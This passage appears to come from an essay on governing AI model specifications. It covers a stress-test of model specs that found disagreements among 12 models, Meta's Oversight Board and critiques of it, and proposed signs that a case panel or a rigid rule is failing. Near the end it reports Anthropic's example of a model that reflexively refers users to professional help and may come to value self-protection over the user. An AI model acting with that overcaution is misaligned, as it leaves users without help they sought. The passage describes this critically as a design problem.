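Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts between principles by generating more than 300,000 requests that each forced a choice between two legitimate values. One asked how to vary prices between regions with different incomes, which sets a company's profits against fairness to poorer customers. They gave the requests to 12 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found more than 70,000 on which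 the models' answers differed significantly.

Some of that was bound to happen, since four companies had trained the models to follow different principles. A comparison of five OpenAI models is more informative because one specification covered them all. On requests that caused a lot of disagreement, all five broke the specification between 5 and 13 times as often as on other requests. Looking for disagreement between models is therefore an easy way to find weak spots in a specification. These rates don't measure how often ordinary users meet these problems, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. OpenAI has since rewritten the specification.

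Even the judges found compliance hard to assess. Three AI models checked the answers against the specification and agreed with one another only moderately.

A developer can use such tests to decide whether more cases would resolve a disagreement. If the models disagree about criminal records only when a reply involves an old conviction, a panel can decide some cases on old convictions and add the best one to the specification as an example. If the models disagree about privacy in every setting, the developer probably hasn't decided how much openness to give up for privacy, and adding more cases won't settle that.

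### Meta's Oversight Board

The longest trial of case-by-case decisions inside a large automated system comes from social media. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The Board began accepting cases in October 2020. By the end of 2021 it had received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases, or about one for every 50,000 appeals. It overruled Meta in 14 of the 20.

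A ruling binds Meta on the post in dispute, and Meta also applies it to identical posts in a similar context where it can. The Board's wider recommendations don't bind the company, but it must answer them publicly. By late 2025 the Board had made more than 300, and by its own count, Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of them.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that reviewing posts one at a time misses the most important choices. Before anyone appeals, a platform has already decided how sensitive its automatic filters should be, how many reviewers to hire for each language, and which posts they see first. A more sensitive filter catches more threats but also removes more jokes. Someone whose joke was deleted can show that the filter made a mistake, but not that the platform chose the wrong setting, because every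 useful setting makes some mistakes. Douek wants regulators to examine these choices directly and to make platforms separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who pursue growth or lobby politicians.

The scale of Meta's moderation supports Douek's argument. In 2022 the Board reported that Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Even if 99% of them were right, a million a day would be wrong. The report was about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and business partners extra review before Meta could remove them. The public learned its size mainly from documents leaked to the *Wall Street Journal* rather than from an appeal.

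A defender of the Board can reply that one case may reveal a fault in the whole system. One of the Board's first cases concerned a Brazilian post about breast cancer, which an automatic filter had removed because the photographs showed nipples. The Board recommended better detection of such posts, and Meta improved its filter. Over 30 days in 2023, the improved filter sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have deleted automatically. The person who wrote the Brazilian post also had a personal grievance, which an annual audit would not have addressed.

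The reply works best for faults that Meta can repair without giving up much elsewhere. Reviewing 2,500 more posts a month costs a company of Meta's size very little. The Board's influence is weaker when the company wants to change the main trade-off. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States without first consulting the Board.

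The Board's record suggests that AI developers should use cases to discover problems as well as to settle complaints. The cross-check opinion also suggests giving a panel the power to ask for figures about the whole system. A panel that sees only the builder's conversation cannot tell whether the developer has too few people checking replies in Portuguese.

### Signs that the cases are linked

A developer may send a conflict to a panel and learn only later that it is interdependent. The thresholds below are untested starting points for a panel that hears a few hundred cases a year.

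**Repeated distinguishing.** Every new area of law needs some distinctions, but a panel should need fewer as its precedents accumulate. It can record how often it departs from the most similar past case, and why. In the nurse's case, a reviewer might make an exception because the user described a patient, which is a fact about that request. A panel that refuses the sixth hotel because its earlier rulings have filled the list relies on a fact about other cases. If more than about a quarter of the distinctions in the last hundred cases rely on facts about other cases, the panel should stop and hand the subject to someone who can set the whole list.

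**Corrections that cause new complaints.** Suppose each ruling leads on average to r new complaints that also need rulings. If r is less than 1, one original complaint produces an average of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) rulings. That is 1.25 rulings when r is 0.2 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r is 1, the complaints never stop. When r reaches 0.5, half of the panel's rulings result from its own earlier rulings, which is a sensible point to move the conflict elsewhere.

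To estimate r, the developer can apply a ruling in some towns a month earlier than in others and compare the number of complaints in the two groups. Without the comparison, it might blame the ruling for complaints prompted by a newspaper story. For the navigation app, it should also count complaints from neighbouring streets.

**Objections from absent parties.** A panel that hears from someone it forgot to invite should usually invite them, but it should worry if new kinds of people keep appearing. It can measure this by listing the groups each ruling affects and counting those that no earlier hearing included. If a third hearing on the same subject still brings in groups that the first two missed, the set of affected people probably depends on the ruling, and the panel won't reach everyone by inviting more groups.

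Some absent people, like the tenant, never learn of the ruling, so they won't object to it. The developer therefore needs to sample the requests whose answers changed and ask the users who made them what they lost.

One sign that case-by-case judgment is failing is that readers can't generalise from the rulings. After a hundred decisions, an outsider who has read them should be able to predict the next few. Suppose 60% of complaints succeed. Someone who always predicts success will be right 60% of the time, so if ten readers of the rulings manage only 62%, they have learned almost nothing from them.

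This may just mean the reviewers contradict each other, which a senior panel can fix. To find out, the developer can give the readers information about the other cases, such as which five hotels are on the list now. If the readers' accuracy rises to 85%, the reviewers have been responding to links between cases, and the conflict needs a different process. If it stays at 62%, the developer should look first at how the reviewers work.

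When a panel hands a conflict to another decision-maker, people who have already won their cases can keep their remedies for the time being. The new decision-maker can use the panel's rulings as evidence of what went wrong, but shouldn't have to treat them as binding, because the panel made each one without seeing the whole arrangement.

### Signs that a rule is too rigid

The opposite mistake is to keep a fixed rule when deciding case by case would work better. Here the reviewers agree on what the rule requires and that the result is wrong, so He and colleagues' measure of disagreement would not detect the problem. A developer can detect it by asking reviewers to record, for each case, what the rule requires and what they would have decided without it. If most of the reviewers would depart from the rule in more than one case in ten, the developer should let a panel make exceptions.

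A second sign is that the same exception keeps recurring. If reviewers have allowed answers in 20 medical emergencies for the same reason, the developer can write the exception into the rule so that reviewers can spend their time on cases that are still uncertain. If the 20 exceptions have nothing in common, a broader principle with worked examples will probably work better than a longer rule.

Rules can also become unnecessary. OpenAI once told its models to show their working before answering problems that required calculation. Later models learned to do this in training, so they no longer needed the instruction. A developer can find such rules by removing rules one at a time and checking whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

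A rigid rule may do harm beyond the cases it covers. Anthropic gives the example of a model that learns to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person. The model may generalize this into a view of itself as caring more about self-protection than about the user, which would then affect other conversations. The developer can check for this with the tests it uses for other spillover.

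Before loosening any rule, the developer needs to check whether the exceptions affect one another. The chatbot can answer a historian's question about an 1890 fraud trial without changing what it should tell the tenant. But if every hotel could ask for an exception to the five-recommendation limit, the limit would soon disappear, and travellers who wanted a short list would have to search through all 30 hotels.
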